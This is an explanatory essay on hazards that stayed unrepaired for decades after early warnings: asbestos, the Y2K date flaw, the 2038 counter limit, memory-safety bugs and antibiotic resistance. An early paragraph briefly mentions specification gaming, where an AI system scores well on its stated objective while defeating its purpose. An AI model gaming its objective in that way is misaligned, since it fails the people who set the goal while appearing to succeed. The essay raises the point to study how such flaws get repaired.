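# Known vulnerabilities that persist for decades despite early warning

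## What is a known vulnerability, and how is the delay in repairing it measured?

A known vulnerability is a weakness whose cause and likely harm an expert has publicly described. Examples include computer programs that stored the year as two digits and would misread 2000, bacteria that survive the drugs meant to kill them, and electricity grids in which one failed line can bring down many others. In each case, nobody dealt with the danger until years, often decades, after specialists had published an accurate description of it.

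A known vulnerability passes through three stages. Somebody notices it, the people with the power to act accept that it is real, and somebody repairs it. Acceptance can take a long time, usually because of disagreements about evidence. Repair can then take a long time too, and at that stage money and authority tend to matter more. The early warning is the first dated public statement that identifies the weakness and the harm it could do. The delay is the number of years from that statement to a repair that removes most of the danger. Many responses do not remove that much. A partial repair that leaves most of the danger in place makes the delay harder to measure, because whoever made it can fairly say that they acted.

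AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. One of the central flaws studied in the field is specification gaming, behaviour that scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Researchers described this flaw long before today's models existed, so people concerned with alignment study this history to learn whether an accurate early description tends to lead to an earlier repair, and what delayed repairs when it did not.

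### The "Late lessons" reports

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen case studies of such delays, including X-rays, benzene, overfishing, mad cow disease and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It was published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies environmental information to governments. The editors asked every author the same four questions. When did the first credible scientific warning appear? What did regulators and others then do or fail to do, and when? What were the costs and benefits, and on whom did they fall? What might help future decisions? The authors, mostly technical specialists, found the question about costs the hardest, and the editors did not attempt a general analysis of it.

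The agency chose hazards on which enough was already known to judge how governments had behaved. The dates are therefore reliable, but the collection can't be used to estimate how often a warning of this kind turns out to be right. The agency later tried to fill that gap with a study of false alarms. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote on ozone, had discovered the ozone hole. Morris Greenberg, co-author of the asbestos chapter, had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, and the other co-author, David Gee, had visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser. The editors disclosed all this and wanted conclusions that reflected "the spirit of the times" rather than hindsight. Still, the verdicts on who should have known better deserve more caution than the dates, which anyone can check.

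The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) kept the approach, using seven questions to structure the cases and outside experts to review them. It added cases on leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and also covered technologies whose harm was still disputed, such as mobile phones.

*Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a 2001 European Environment Agency volume edited by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, urges governments to pay for long-term monitoring, look for blind spots inside the leading scientific discipline, and stop treating "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". It says regulators should listen to workers and local people as well as specialists, and stay independent of the firms they regulate. They should also check how a technology behaves in actual use, compare it with the alternatives, and act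 on reasonable grounds for concern. In many of the volume's cases, adequate information existed well before decisive regulation, but it never reached the decision-makers or they discounted it. In the preface, the agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, judged that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

In *More or less precaution?*, part of the European Environment Agency's second volume, Gee counted precautionary action in only five of 34 case studies and listed seven barriers behind the delays in the rest. The first is opposition from powerful corporations. Others include short-termism and the gap between the evidence scientists want before they call something a cause and the weaker evidence that would justify a precaution. Another is that market prices leave out externalities, meaning harm that falls on people other than those who decide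 whether to prevent it. The agency also points to lock-in, where an early choice is hard to reverse because people have built much else on it.

### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that insulates against heat and fire. Mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed over a hundred products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women factory inspectors in Britain, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades whose danger to health was easily demonstrated. She cited lung injuries that doctors had attributed to the work, and reported that a government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. Her account appeared in the Chief Inspector's annual report. According to *Asbestos*, the chapter by Gee and Greenberg that supplies most of this history, nobody refuted her account,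 but officials ignored it and two similar observations by women inspectors in 1909 and 1910.

A year after Deane's report, Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The patient said that ten people had been working in the carding room when he started, and that he was the only one left alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906. He added that factories were by then said to take considerable trouble over the dust, so the disease was less likely. No one checked the story of the nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported some fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

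Murray's remark about cleaner factories contains a mistake that others repeated for most of the century. Asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear, so a doctor can only measure the effect of old dust levels. By then the factory is somewhat cleaner, and its managers argue that today's air is safe. Nobody can test that claim for another few decades, when the air is cleaner again and managers can repeat the argument. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". In 2013 the European Environment Agency described much the same problem in fast-moving technologies generally, where the makers have modified the product by the time clear evidence of harm exists and can again claim that it is safe.

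Healthy old workers also gave false reassurance that the dust was safe. Managers and workers could point to the pensioners at the firm's annual party, but the people the dust had killed were missing from that group. Deane had anticipated this too, writing in 1898 that some workers thrive in every unhealthy trade, that only comparing death rates would settle the matter, and that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect the figures.

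By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were already declining to cover asbestos workers, although British official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 had found too little evidence to justify further action. Acceptance of the danger came in 1930, when Merewether and Price, two government inspectors, published the first health study of asbestos workers. Of the 363 people they studied, a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate rose from zero among those with less than four years in the trade to 66 per cent among those with twenty years or more. The study included only people still at work, so the true rates were probably higher.

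The rules that followed in 1931 were the first in the world to control asbestos dust, and they also introduced medical checks and compensation. They were a partial repair because they covered parts of the manufacturing process but not the people who used the products, such as insulation workers, who were at greater risk. The authorities brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

Meanwhile, the danger proved larger than Deane had described. Doctors reported lung cancers in asbestos workers from the 1930s. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study of workers at a factory in Rochdale, whose directors had tried to suppress the findings. After twenty years of exposure, the workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa found earlier contact with asbestos in 45 of 47 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.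 For some of the victims, the only contact had been playing on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

Britain's next rules, in 1969, set a limit of two fibres per cubic centimetre of air. *Asbestos and disease* explains how this limit was calculated. Experts estimated that one worker in a hundred would develop scarring after a cumulative dose of 100 fibre-years, where a fibre-year is one fibre per cubic centimetre breathed for a year. A worker exposed to two fibres for a working life of fifty years would receive exactly that dose. The calculation did not include cancer, and it may also have underestimated the risk of scarring. Julian Peto, a cancer researcher, told a later government inquiry that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that limit.

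Money was part of the reason for the slow pace. Turner Brothers, the firm that owned the Rochdale factory, made a profit of almost £9 million in 1965, while sick workers, their families, the health service and building owners bore most of the damage. Substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, but asbestos stayed cheap because its price covered so little of the cost of the harm, and industry cartels tried to keep the substitutes off the market. Britain introduced stricter limits and a licensing scheme in 1984, after a television documentary about a woman who had developed mesothelioma from a few months' factory work. France banned all asbestos in 1997, and Britain adopted a ban in 1998 that took effect the following year.

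### Where the count starts

The delay, as defined above, is 101 years, from 1898 to 1999. Other definitions would change the result considerably.

| Count starts at | Years to the 1931 rules | Years to the 1984 controls | Years to the 1999 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion: Deane, 1898 | 33 | 86 | 101 |
| First strong study: Merewether and Price, 1930 | 1 | 54 | 69 |
| First official acceptance: rules and compensation, 1931 | 0 | 53 | 68 |
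| Strong study of lung cancer: Doll, 1955 | – | 29 | 44 |
| Expert agreement on mesothelioma, 1964 | – | 20 | 35 |

An official in 1931 could thus have claimed a delay of one year. Gee and Greenberg note that the British government took about thirty years after Doll's paper to accept lung cancer from asbestos as grounds for compensation, and then only in people who also had asbestosis. The ban came only about fourteen years after that acceptance. Official acceptance is a poor starting point because the longer a government refuses to accept a danger, the shorter its delay appears.

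The choice between the remaining dates depends on how much proof is required. The European Environment Agency distinguishes several levels of proof that laws and institutions use, from "scientific suspicion of risk" through "reasonable grounds for concern" and the "balance of evidence" to proof "beyond all reasonable doubt". Deane's report probably belongs near the bottom of that scale. Merewether later wrote that there were reasonable grounds for suspicion by 1911, after experiments with rats. The 1930 survey settled the matter for asbestosis, and the work of the early 1960s did so for mesothelioma.

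There is a decent case against measuring the delay from 1898. The agency had asked its authors for a credible *scientific* warning, and Gee and Greenberg concede that contemporaries might not have classed the inspectors' reports as expert opinion. Deane also warned of damaged lungs and knew nothing of mesothelioma, which makes up most of the European deaths that researchers projected a century later. It would be unfair to blame the officials of 1900 for those deaths. Still, Deane's warning was public, it named the cause and a harm that proved real, and it came from someone whose job was to judge such things. The dust controls it called for would also have reduced the cancers, even if nobody foresaw them. So 1898 is the right starting date for measuring how long the danger lasted after someone had described it, and 1964 is fairer for measuring how long governments tolerated the danger after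 they had no good reason left to doubt it.

Even when the delay is counted only from 1965, the harm appears large. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands, cited by Gee and Greenberg, estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the country some 34,000 victims, compared with the 52,600 that a Dutch ministry expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace is a campaigning group, so the estimate is best treated as rough, but even if it were much too high, the 28-year delay would still have done substantial harm.

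### Where the count stops

People use a ban to mark the date of repair partly because it is easy to date. But asbestos use had already fallen steeply by the time of the 1999 ban. Imports into the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s and fell from over 800,000 tonnes a year in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993. If a repair means removing most of the danger, the British controls of 1984 could arguably count as the repair, which would shorten the delay from 101 years to 86.

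One can also argue for a later date, because a ban on new asbestos does not remove the old material from walls and ceilings. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* (2026), counted 2,146 deaths from mesothelioma in 2024, many due to exposure before the 1980s. *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) puts deaths from all asbestos diseases at around 5,000 a year. These figures are a bad guide to whether the ban worked, because mesothelioma appears on average about forty years after exposure. If the delay were measured until the deaths stopped, even a perfect repair would look like a failure for decades.

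The delay also varies by country. Sweden banned blue asbestos in 1973 and, as *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986* recounts, had a near-total ban by 1986, thirteen years before Britain. *Banning Asbestos in New Zealand, 1936–2016, an 80-Year Long Saga* counts its eighty years from a paragraph on asbestosis in a bulletin from the country's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research. Counting from Deane's 1898 warning would give 118 years. The local date is arguably more damning, since New Zealand's own asbestos era had not yet begun when the bulletin came out.

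## Why did two-digit years wait for a deadline, and what happens to software flaws without one?

Unlike asbestos, the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had a deadline known to everyone who understood the flaw. Programs that stored 1968 as 68 would read 2000 as 1900, so they had to be repaired by 31 December 1999. Programmers had been writing years this way since the 1950s, but most organisations left the repair until the second half of the 1990s.

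### The date error

A loan that runs from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005 lasts seven years. A program with two-digit years calculates 05 − 98 and gets −93. If it stores the result in a field with no place for a minus sign, the answer becomes 93, and any interest calculated from it is badly wrong. The example comes from *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), a report by the US Senate committee that oversaw the problem. The committee gave the negative answer as −7 rather than −93, which looks like a mistake.

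Ages go wrong in the same way. In 1999, a program calculates the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39. A year later it calculates 00 − 60, which gives −60, or 60 if the program drops the sign. In January 2000 the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated children born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied their parents a family subsidy. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's Y2K work in the 1990s, collected this and many other cases in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). In another, a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a hundred years' rental of one film.

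The error in a subtraction is always exactly a century. If the true interval is shorter than that, adding 100 to a negative answer corrects it (−93 + 100 = 7). But a programmer has to find every place that needs this correction, and dates also caused trouble without any subtraction. Files sorted by year put 00 before 99, so an automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve as its latest bulletin. Some programmers had used 99 as a code for "last record in the file". Others knew that century years are not normally leap years but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400, so they left 29 February out of 2000.

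### Why programmers left out the century

Leaving out the century was sensible at first. Business data sat on punched cards with 80 columns, one character to a column. By the Senate committee's figures, main memory for an IBM 7094 cost about a dollar per byte in the early 1960s, against a dollar per million bytes in 1999. *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (Invention & Technology, 1999) roughly estimates the saving. Writing 05/28/1999 as 052899 shortens it from ten characters to six, and the century accounts for two of the four removed. If dates made up about 3 per cent of stored data, dropping the century saved on the order of 1 per cent of all storage. That mattered in 1963, when a company paid $175 a month to lease one megabyte of disk.

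Programmers kept using two-digit years long after storage prices stopped justifying them. Allowing for inflation, disk space in 1963 cost about 9,000 times its 1999 price. By the early 1970s the ratio was 1,300, and by the early 1980s it was only 22. COBOL, the language most business software used, didn't require two-digit years either. It let the programmer declare the size of every item in a "picture clause", so a year could be PIC 99 or PIC 9999. According to Time's *The History And The Hype* (1999), Bob Bemer, the IBM programmer who created the clause, did so partly for Mormon genealogists who needed dates from other centuries. Four-digit years were therefore available some forty years before the deadline, and required two more keystrokes and a little more space.

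IBM could have dropped two-digit years in 1964 with the System/360, a new line of computers that had room for four-digit years. But just before the launch, Honeywell announced a cheap machine that could run programs written for IBM's older 1401. IBM feared for its sales and hurried out hardware that let the System/360 run them too. Customers kept their old programs and were locked into the old date format. New programs had to exchange data with old ones, so programmers used two digits in those as well, and every such program made a later change more expensive. The Pentagon also required two-digit years in its own COBOL code.

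Few of the people involved expected the code to last. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve in the 1990s, had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s. He reportedly told Congress in 1998 that it had never occurred to his colleagues that the programs would be used for more than a few years.

### The warnings of 1971, 1979 and 1993

*What's the Date?* (1971), which writers on Y2K often treat as the first published warning and credit to Bemer, does not mention the year 2000. It appeared unsigned in the *Honeywell Computer Journal*, and the Computer History Museum lists it as his. The article is mostly about the order in which people write the day, month and year. Its one sentence on short years advises "extreme caution" in using the two-digit and even one-digit years allowed by the new American standard for mechanical processing.

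Bemer's papers from the time suggest that the order of day, month and year bothered him more than the missing century. In July 1970, when he worked at General Electric, he drafted a directive for converting the company's stored dates to the form YYMMDD, with a two-digit year. In August he wrote to the editor of *Science* to complain about the magazine's day-month-year dates. He was following the standards bodies. The proposed American standard of January 1970, *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*, made two digits the rule and four an option for "certain applications". The international draft made four digits the rule and two the option. According to *Time*'s chronology, Bemer and 47 other computer scientists were lobbying for four-digit years as early as 1960, and the US standards bureau kept two digits in 1967 under pressure from the Pentagon. So he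 may already have argued for four digits and lost.

An early warning, as defined above, has to identify both the weakness and the harm. The 1971 article barely identifies the weakness. Bemer's next article, "Time and the Computer", published in the magazine *Interface Age* in 1979, identifies both. *Time* quotes him as telling programmers in it, "Don't drop the first two digits. The program may well fail from ambiguity." In a 1997 statement, Bemer dated his warning to 1979, which makes the delay about twenty years.

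Hardly anyone took notice in 1979, and Bemer retired three years later. Others kept rediscovering the problem. Peter de Jager, a young computer operator at IBM in Canada, told his manager in 1977 or 1978 (he has given both dates) that the banking system they ran would fail in 2000. The manager told him to relax because somebody would fix it by then. In January 1985, a message titled *Computer bugs in the year 2000* on Usenet, an early discussion network, described the harm in detail. A backup tape made on 1 October 1999 and meant to be kept for four months would carry the expiry date 02/01/00, and the computer would treat it as expired the next morning.

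De Jager joked about the problem with colleagues for years. On 1 January 1990, an office system at his workplace that stored the year as a single digit went wrong when 9 rolled over to 0. He set his own computer's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched it off, waited ten minutes and switched it on again. The date came up as 1984, he recalled in an oral history published by Columbia Engineering. In September 1993 he published *Doomsday 2000* in *Computerworld*, then a leading trade magazine (De Jager, 1993). He compared his profession to a driver who can see the crash coming and predicted a repair bill of billions of dollars. He thought the dates themselves were a smaller part of the problem than "our reluctance to address the problem".

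This warning worked, but slowly. A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 found that 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 per cent of senior managers. Only 8 per cent of the organisations had carried out a full audit. A few organisations had started much earlier. The New York Stock Exchange finished its repairs by the end of 1996, after seven years' work and $30 million.

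De Jager's language was more frightening than Bemer's, which may have helped, but the closer deadline probably helped more. In 1979 a manager could expect to have moved on before the failures came, and by 1995 that was no longer true. Programs that handled future dates were also failing already. In the late 1980s a British supermarket, reportedly Marks & Spencer, had rejected tinned meat with an expiry date in 2000 because its stock system treated the tins as nearly ninety years old. A threat from their auditors finally got company boards' attention. By 1997 most audit firms had written to clients that they could not approve the accounts in the usual way without proof that essential systems would work through 2000. Thomas credits these letters with a rush of activity.

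### How people repaired the dates

The thorough repair was date expansion, rewriting every two-digit year as four digits in programs, files and databases. De Jager explained that this was so laborious because a bank might have more than 50,000 programs, with the output of one serving as the input of another. Changing one program therefore meant changing its neighbours, then their neighbours, and eventually the software of outside suppliers.

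Windowing was cheaper. The data kept their two-digit years, and the program worked out the century from a rule, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The loan in the earlier example then runs from 1998 to 2005, or seven years. But all connected systems had to use the same cut-off. If one company's window ended at 19 and another's at 49, the first would read 35 as 1935 and the second would read it as 2035. The repair also stops working once dates pass the end of the window, which is 2019 in the first example.

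Many companies replaced their systems, which suppliers and consultants tended to recommend because it earned them more. Some of the replacements ran late, and companies cut testing short to meet the deadline. Other companies set their system clocks back to an earlier year.

Finding the dates was often harder than changing them. Thomas addressed sixty departmental IT directors from a large British group, and none was confident they could rebuild the key systems without introducing errors. Staff had made changes in private copies, left no documentation and moved to other jobs. Bemer, who had come out of retirement to found a Y2K company, cited an estimate that up to 40 per cent of the original source code had disappeared. He was selling a method that worked without source code, so he had a reason to quote a high figure.

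Before 2000, the research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of the two-digit year problem at $600 billion. Capers Jones, a software researcher, estimated it at over $1.6 trillion, including more than $300 billion for lawsuits and damages. Later estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas admits that the evidence for them is weak. The United States spent about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion within the federal government.

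In 1996 consultants charged $1 to $2 per line of code for the repairs and expected to charge more than $4 by 1998, as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools improved so much that the price fell to a few pennies. Companies that started late cheaply acquired tools that early starters had paid to develop, which is one reason postponing a repair can be rational for a single company. The better tools also made earlier forecasts look too pessimistic. In December 1997 a congressional subcommittee calculated that, at their current pace, the Departments of Energy and Labor would finish their most important repairs in 2019. Ed Yourdon, a well-known software consultant, told his subscribers flatly that the federal government would not finish in time.

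### The disclosure act of 1998

Many companies used the same equipment, so they could save each other a lot of work by sharing test results. Their lawyers discouraged this because if a firm called a product safe and it then failed, customers could sue over the statement. Several industries told the Senate committee that they were withholding information for this reason.

The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act (1998) lowered that risk. It became law on 19 October, about fourteen months before the deadline. If a company labelled a written statement as a Y2K readiness disclosure, opponents in a civil case generally could not use it against the company to prove that what it said was true. Someone suing over a false statement had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it was material and that the company had known it was false, had meant to deceive, or had been reckless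 about its accuracy. A company that repeated someone else's statement had similar protection. Until July 2001, competitors could also cooperate on repairs without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts.

Congress limited the protection to statements about the problem and left claims over the failures themselves largely alone. Regulators could still bring cases, and the act did not protect what companies told investors in securities filings or consumers in advertisements. It required little of the government, which only had to stop penalising honest mistakes. It also came late, when many large organisations were well into the work, and it is hard to say how much difference it made.

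### What failed

Few of the failures on and after 1 January 2000 lasted long. Thomas lists fifteen nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, along with rejected credit cards, a stopped oil pumping station in Turkey and birth certificates that gave British babies a birth year of 1900. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

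The worst case he describes took much longer to notice. Nine British hospitals used a laboratory system called PathLAN to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy, a risk that depends on the mother's age. From January 2000 the program miscalculated the women's ages. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some with high-risk pregnancies were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

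### Was the spending necessary?

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and prominent critic, called Y2K "so much ado about nothing". He argued that computers had been getting dates and times wrong throughout the 1980s and 1990s, mostly over mundane things like daylight saving time, without serious consequences. Other critics point to countries that spent less. Figures from the UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center, which Thomas quotes, put spending in 1999 at about $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. The centre used telephone lines as a rough measure of how many computers a country had. If the spending had prevented a disaster, one would expect Italy and Venezuela to have suffered much more than the United States. Even the Senate committee, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

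The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the countries did not repair their systems independently. When a large customer made a supplier correct its software, the supplier's other customers in any country could get the correction too. Late starters also had better tools, and many turned their clocks back. The figures on how much each country suffered are also poor. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. Its chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

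Better evidence comes from organisations that set their clocks forward before making repairs, because those tests showed what would have failed without them. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out and the time clocks stopped working, so the company could not have paid its staff. A Swedish utility tried it on a nuclear reactor, and the computers shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. People remembered these cases because they were dramatic, and less selective tests suggest that faults were less common. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10 per cent used dates, and 4 per cent of those, roughly three controllers, had a fault. Kraft would still have had to stop the affected production lines.

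The critics have a good case on embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per cent. Some suppliers had also refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, so that they could sell customers a new model. The Senate committee judged the whole expense justified, but it relied on testimony from 1998 and early 1999, before the estimate for chips fell. In 2009, Slate complained that the committee had avoided any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent.

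The practical alternative was to wait for systems to break and then repair them. For a jammed ticket machine, this would have been fine and much cheaper. It would have worked badly where the program kept running and produced wrong answers, as PathLAN did, or where thousands of firms needed the same few programmers in the same week. The repairs to banking, payroll, medical and other business software were probably worth the money, but much of the spending on chips and new equipment probably was not. Nobody seems to have measured how much. Still, those who paid for it in 1998 had reasonable grounds, and it would be hindsight bias to call them foolish because the chips turned out to be sound.

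### Repairs that only postponed the error, and the year 2038

The Senate committee warned in February 2000 that organisations still had to replace their temporary patches with permanent repairs, and that most of the fixes abroad were clock rollbacks. Once the deadline had passed, there was much less pressure to make the permanent repairs. Thomas said in 2017 that nobody knew how many systems would fail as their windows, the ranges of two-digit years they read as this century, ran out. A system that reads only 00 to 19 as this century will turn 2020 into 1920. The start-up software in some personal computers of the 1990s reads 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079, so it will go wrong in 2080. Glass (1997), a columnist for programmers, was already writing about the next date crisis three years before the 2000 deadline.

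The year 2038 problem has a different cause. Unix, the family of operating systems from which Linux and much other software descend, counts time in seconds from the start of 1 January 1970. Many programs store this count in 32 binary digits, one of which holds the sign, so the largest number they can store is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The count reaches that number at 03:14:07 Universal Time on 19 January 2038. One second later it wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which programs interpret as 13 December 1901. Changing two-digit years to four doesn't fix this, because the limit is in the counter. As with Y2K, programs that calculate future dates fail first. Software that used such a counter to work out the last payment on a thirty-year mortgage would have failed from January 2008.

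A 64-bit counter removes the problem for about 292 billion years, and most modern computers already use one. The problem remains in older 32-bit devices and in file formats and databases that store times in only 32 bits. Linux developers made the core of the system safe on 32-bit machines in 2020. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, converted nearly all its remaining 32-bit software in its August 2025 release, leaving out one old type of processor to avoid breaking existing programs. This work was early compared with Y2K repairs. Industrial equipment that nobody updates is a bigger worry, since some of it will still be running in 2038.

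### Memory errors, which have no deadline

A program sets aside a fixed stretch of memory, called a buffer, for incoming data. If it does not check the length of that data, a long message runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which may include the address of the next instruction the computer will carry out. An attacker can use a carefully chosen message to replace that address and make the machine run the attacker's own code.

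James Anderson, a security consultant, described an attack of this kind in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. An operating system function copied data without properly checking the addresses, so a user could overwrite part of the supervising program and take control of the machine. The remedy already existed by then. In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Tony Hoare recalled that a programming system his team built in the early 1960s checked every access to a list of data. Years later, the team offered customers the option of switching the checks off to gain speed, and the customers unanimously declined.

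Most of the industry did not adopt automatic checks that data fits the memory set aside for it. C, the language used for Unix and much later software, leaves these checks to the programmer. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the internet. It spread partly by sending 536 bytes to a service that had set aside space for 512. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, around a tenth of the internet at the time, though that number began as a rough guess.

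The Morris worm made the flaw famous, and the industry responded with partial repairs. Programmers corrected individual errors as they found them. Later systems placed marker values in memory to detect overwriting, or shuffled memory addresses. These repairs made attacks harder, but programmers kept adding new errors of the same kind. In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70 per cent of the security flaws it repaired each year were still memory errors.

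Two-digit years would have embarrassed, in the same week, every company that had not fixed them. An overflow bug may sit unnoticed for twenty years, and when somebody exploits it, customers usually bear most of the loss rather than the firm that wrote the code. There was never a year when rewriting everything was obviously urgent.

Google's experience with Android, its operating system for phones, suggests that fixing the problem doesn't require rewriting all the old code. From about 2019 its engineers wrote more and more of their new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which automatically prevent most memory errors, and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025, according to the company. Most such errors are in recent code, because people gradually find and correct the ones in older code.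 More than fifty years after Anderson's study, Android has made substantial progress towards fixing the problem, but a large amount of other software has not.

### Old government systems and AI

Governments still run a lot of the kind of software that Y2K programmers patched. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on eleven old federal systems most in need of modernisation. Eight used outdated programming languages, four relied on hardware or software its makers no longer supported, and seven had known security weaknesses.

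AI may change the cost of fixing these flaws, much as automated tools changed the cost of Y2K repairs. The closest comparison is a 2025 study by Google engineers, who had to widen identification numbers from 32 to 64 bits throughout the company's advertising software, which is nearly the same task as expanding a date. Over twelve months, three developers used a language model to carry out 39 such migrations. The model produced about 74 per cent of the code changes, and the developers estimated that it halved the time they needed. That estimate did not come from a controlled comparison, but AI models have improved considerably since then, so they probably save more time today.

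Google's engineers also had all the source code in one place and automated tests to show whether a change had broken anything. Owners of old systems often lack these advantages. An agency with a forty-year-old payment system may first have to work out what the program is supposed to do, including rules recorded only in the code. AI can also help with this by explaining old code in plain language and writing the missing tests, but officials still have to decide whether each oddity in the system is a mistake or a legal requirement.

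## Why did antibiotic resistance spread for eighty years after the first warning?

Scientists described the danger of antibiotic resistance before most patients could get penicillin. Resistance kept spreading because bacteria keep evolving for as long as people use antibiotics against them. Doctors and farmers can slow this by using the drugs less, and drug companies can replace the ones that stop working, but nobody can stop it permanently.

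### The warnings of 1940 to 1945

In December 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, two of the Oxford scientists who turned penicillin into a medicine, reported that *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, produced an enzyme that destroyed penicillin. In 1942 the American researchers Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon found that staphylococci, which cause boils and wound infections, had become harder to kill with penicillin in some patients during treatment.

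These papers described the weakness for specialists, and Fleming (1945) explained the harm to a wider audience in *Penicillin*, his Nobel lecture of 11 December. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little to kill the streptococci causing it. Mr X passes the surviving, resistant bacteria to his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works. Fleming's moral was that anyone who used penicillin should use enough. Counted from this lecture, the delay is almost 81 years so far.

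### How resistance arises and spreads

When a bacterium divides, it copies its DNA and occasionally makes a mistake. A few of these mistakes happen to protect it from an antibiotic, for example by changing the part of the cell that the drug attacks. Other bacteria already carry resistance genes, which are far older than medicine because moulds and soil bacteria have always made antibiotics. The drug kills the unprotected bacteria and leaves the rest.

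Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, ten of them resistant. After treatment only those ten remain, with no competitors. If they divide once an hour, they will number about 1.3 billion after 27 hours (10 × 2²⁷). In a healthy patient the immune system usually kills the few survivors first. But the drug also reaches the trillions of harmless bacteria in the patient's gut and favours the resistant ones there too, even when the patient takes the right dose.

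Fleming's fear of underdosing covered only part of the problem. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that 14 per cent of staphylococcal infections were resistant to penicillin in 1946 and 59 per cent in 1948. Resistant strains were spreading from patient to patient in a hospital where doctors, not patients, chose the doses. The streptococcus that usually causes strep throat has still not become resistant to penicillin. Fleming's advice may also have done some harm, because it encouraged long courses where shorter ones often work as well.

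If bacteria could pass resistance genes only to their descendants, resistance would stay fairly local and would often fade once people stopped using the drug, because resistant bacteria tend to grow a little more slowly than others. Experts in the 1950s assumed that resistance spread only this way, so they were confident that resistance on a farm would stay there.

Bacteria can also pass genes to one another. Many carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A bacterium with a suitable plasmid attaches to another by a thin tube and draws it close. One strand of the plasmid's DNA crosses over, and each cell then builds the missing second strand, so both have a complete plasmid that they can pass on. The recipient can belong to a different species, so a harmless *E. coli* in a pig's gut can pass resistance to a dangerous *Salmonella*.

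One plasmid often carries resistance to several drugs. A farmer who uses tetracycline can therefore favour bacteria that also resist ampicillin, even if no animal on the farm has received ampicillin. Cutting the use of one drug achieves little while people still use another that the same plasmid protects against.

### Penicillin for pigs

In 1949 researchers at the American drug maker Lederle found that small, regular doses of antibiotics made farm animals grow faster on less feed. Britain had restricted penicillin to prescription in 1947 for fear of resistance, but in 1953 it allowed farmers to buy feed containing penicillin or a tetracycline without a prescription. *Swann Song* (Kirchhelle, 2018) shows from government files that officials wanted more meat and fewer feed imports, and were keener on the change than many farmers. One Conservative MP asked "whether we have all gone mad to want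 to give penicillin to pigs", and health officials objected that the 1947 law existed to prevent exactly this kind of unrestricted use. Raphael Braude, an animal nutritionist, answered the officials that doctors could use other antibiotics if penicillin failed.

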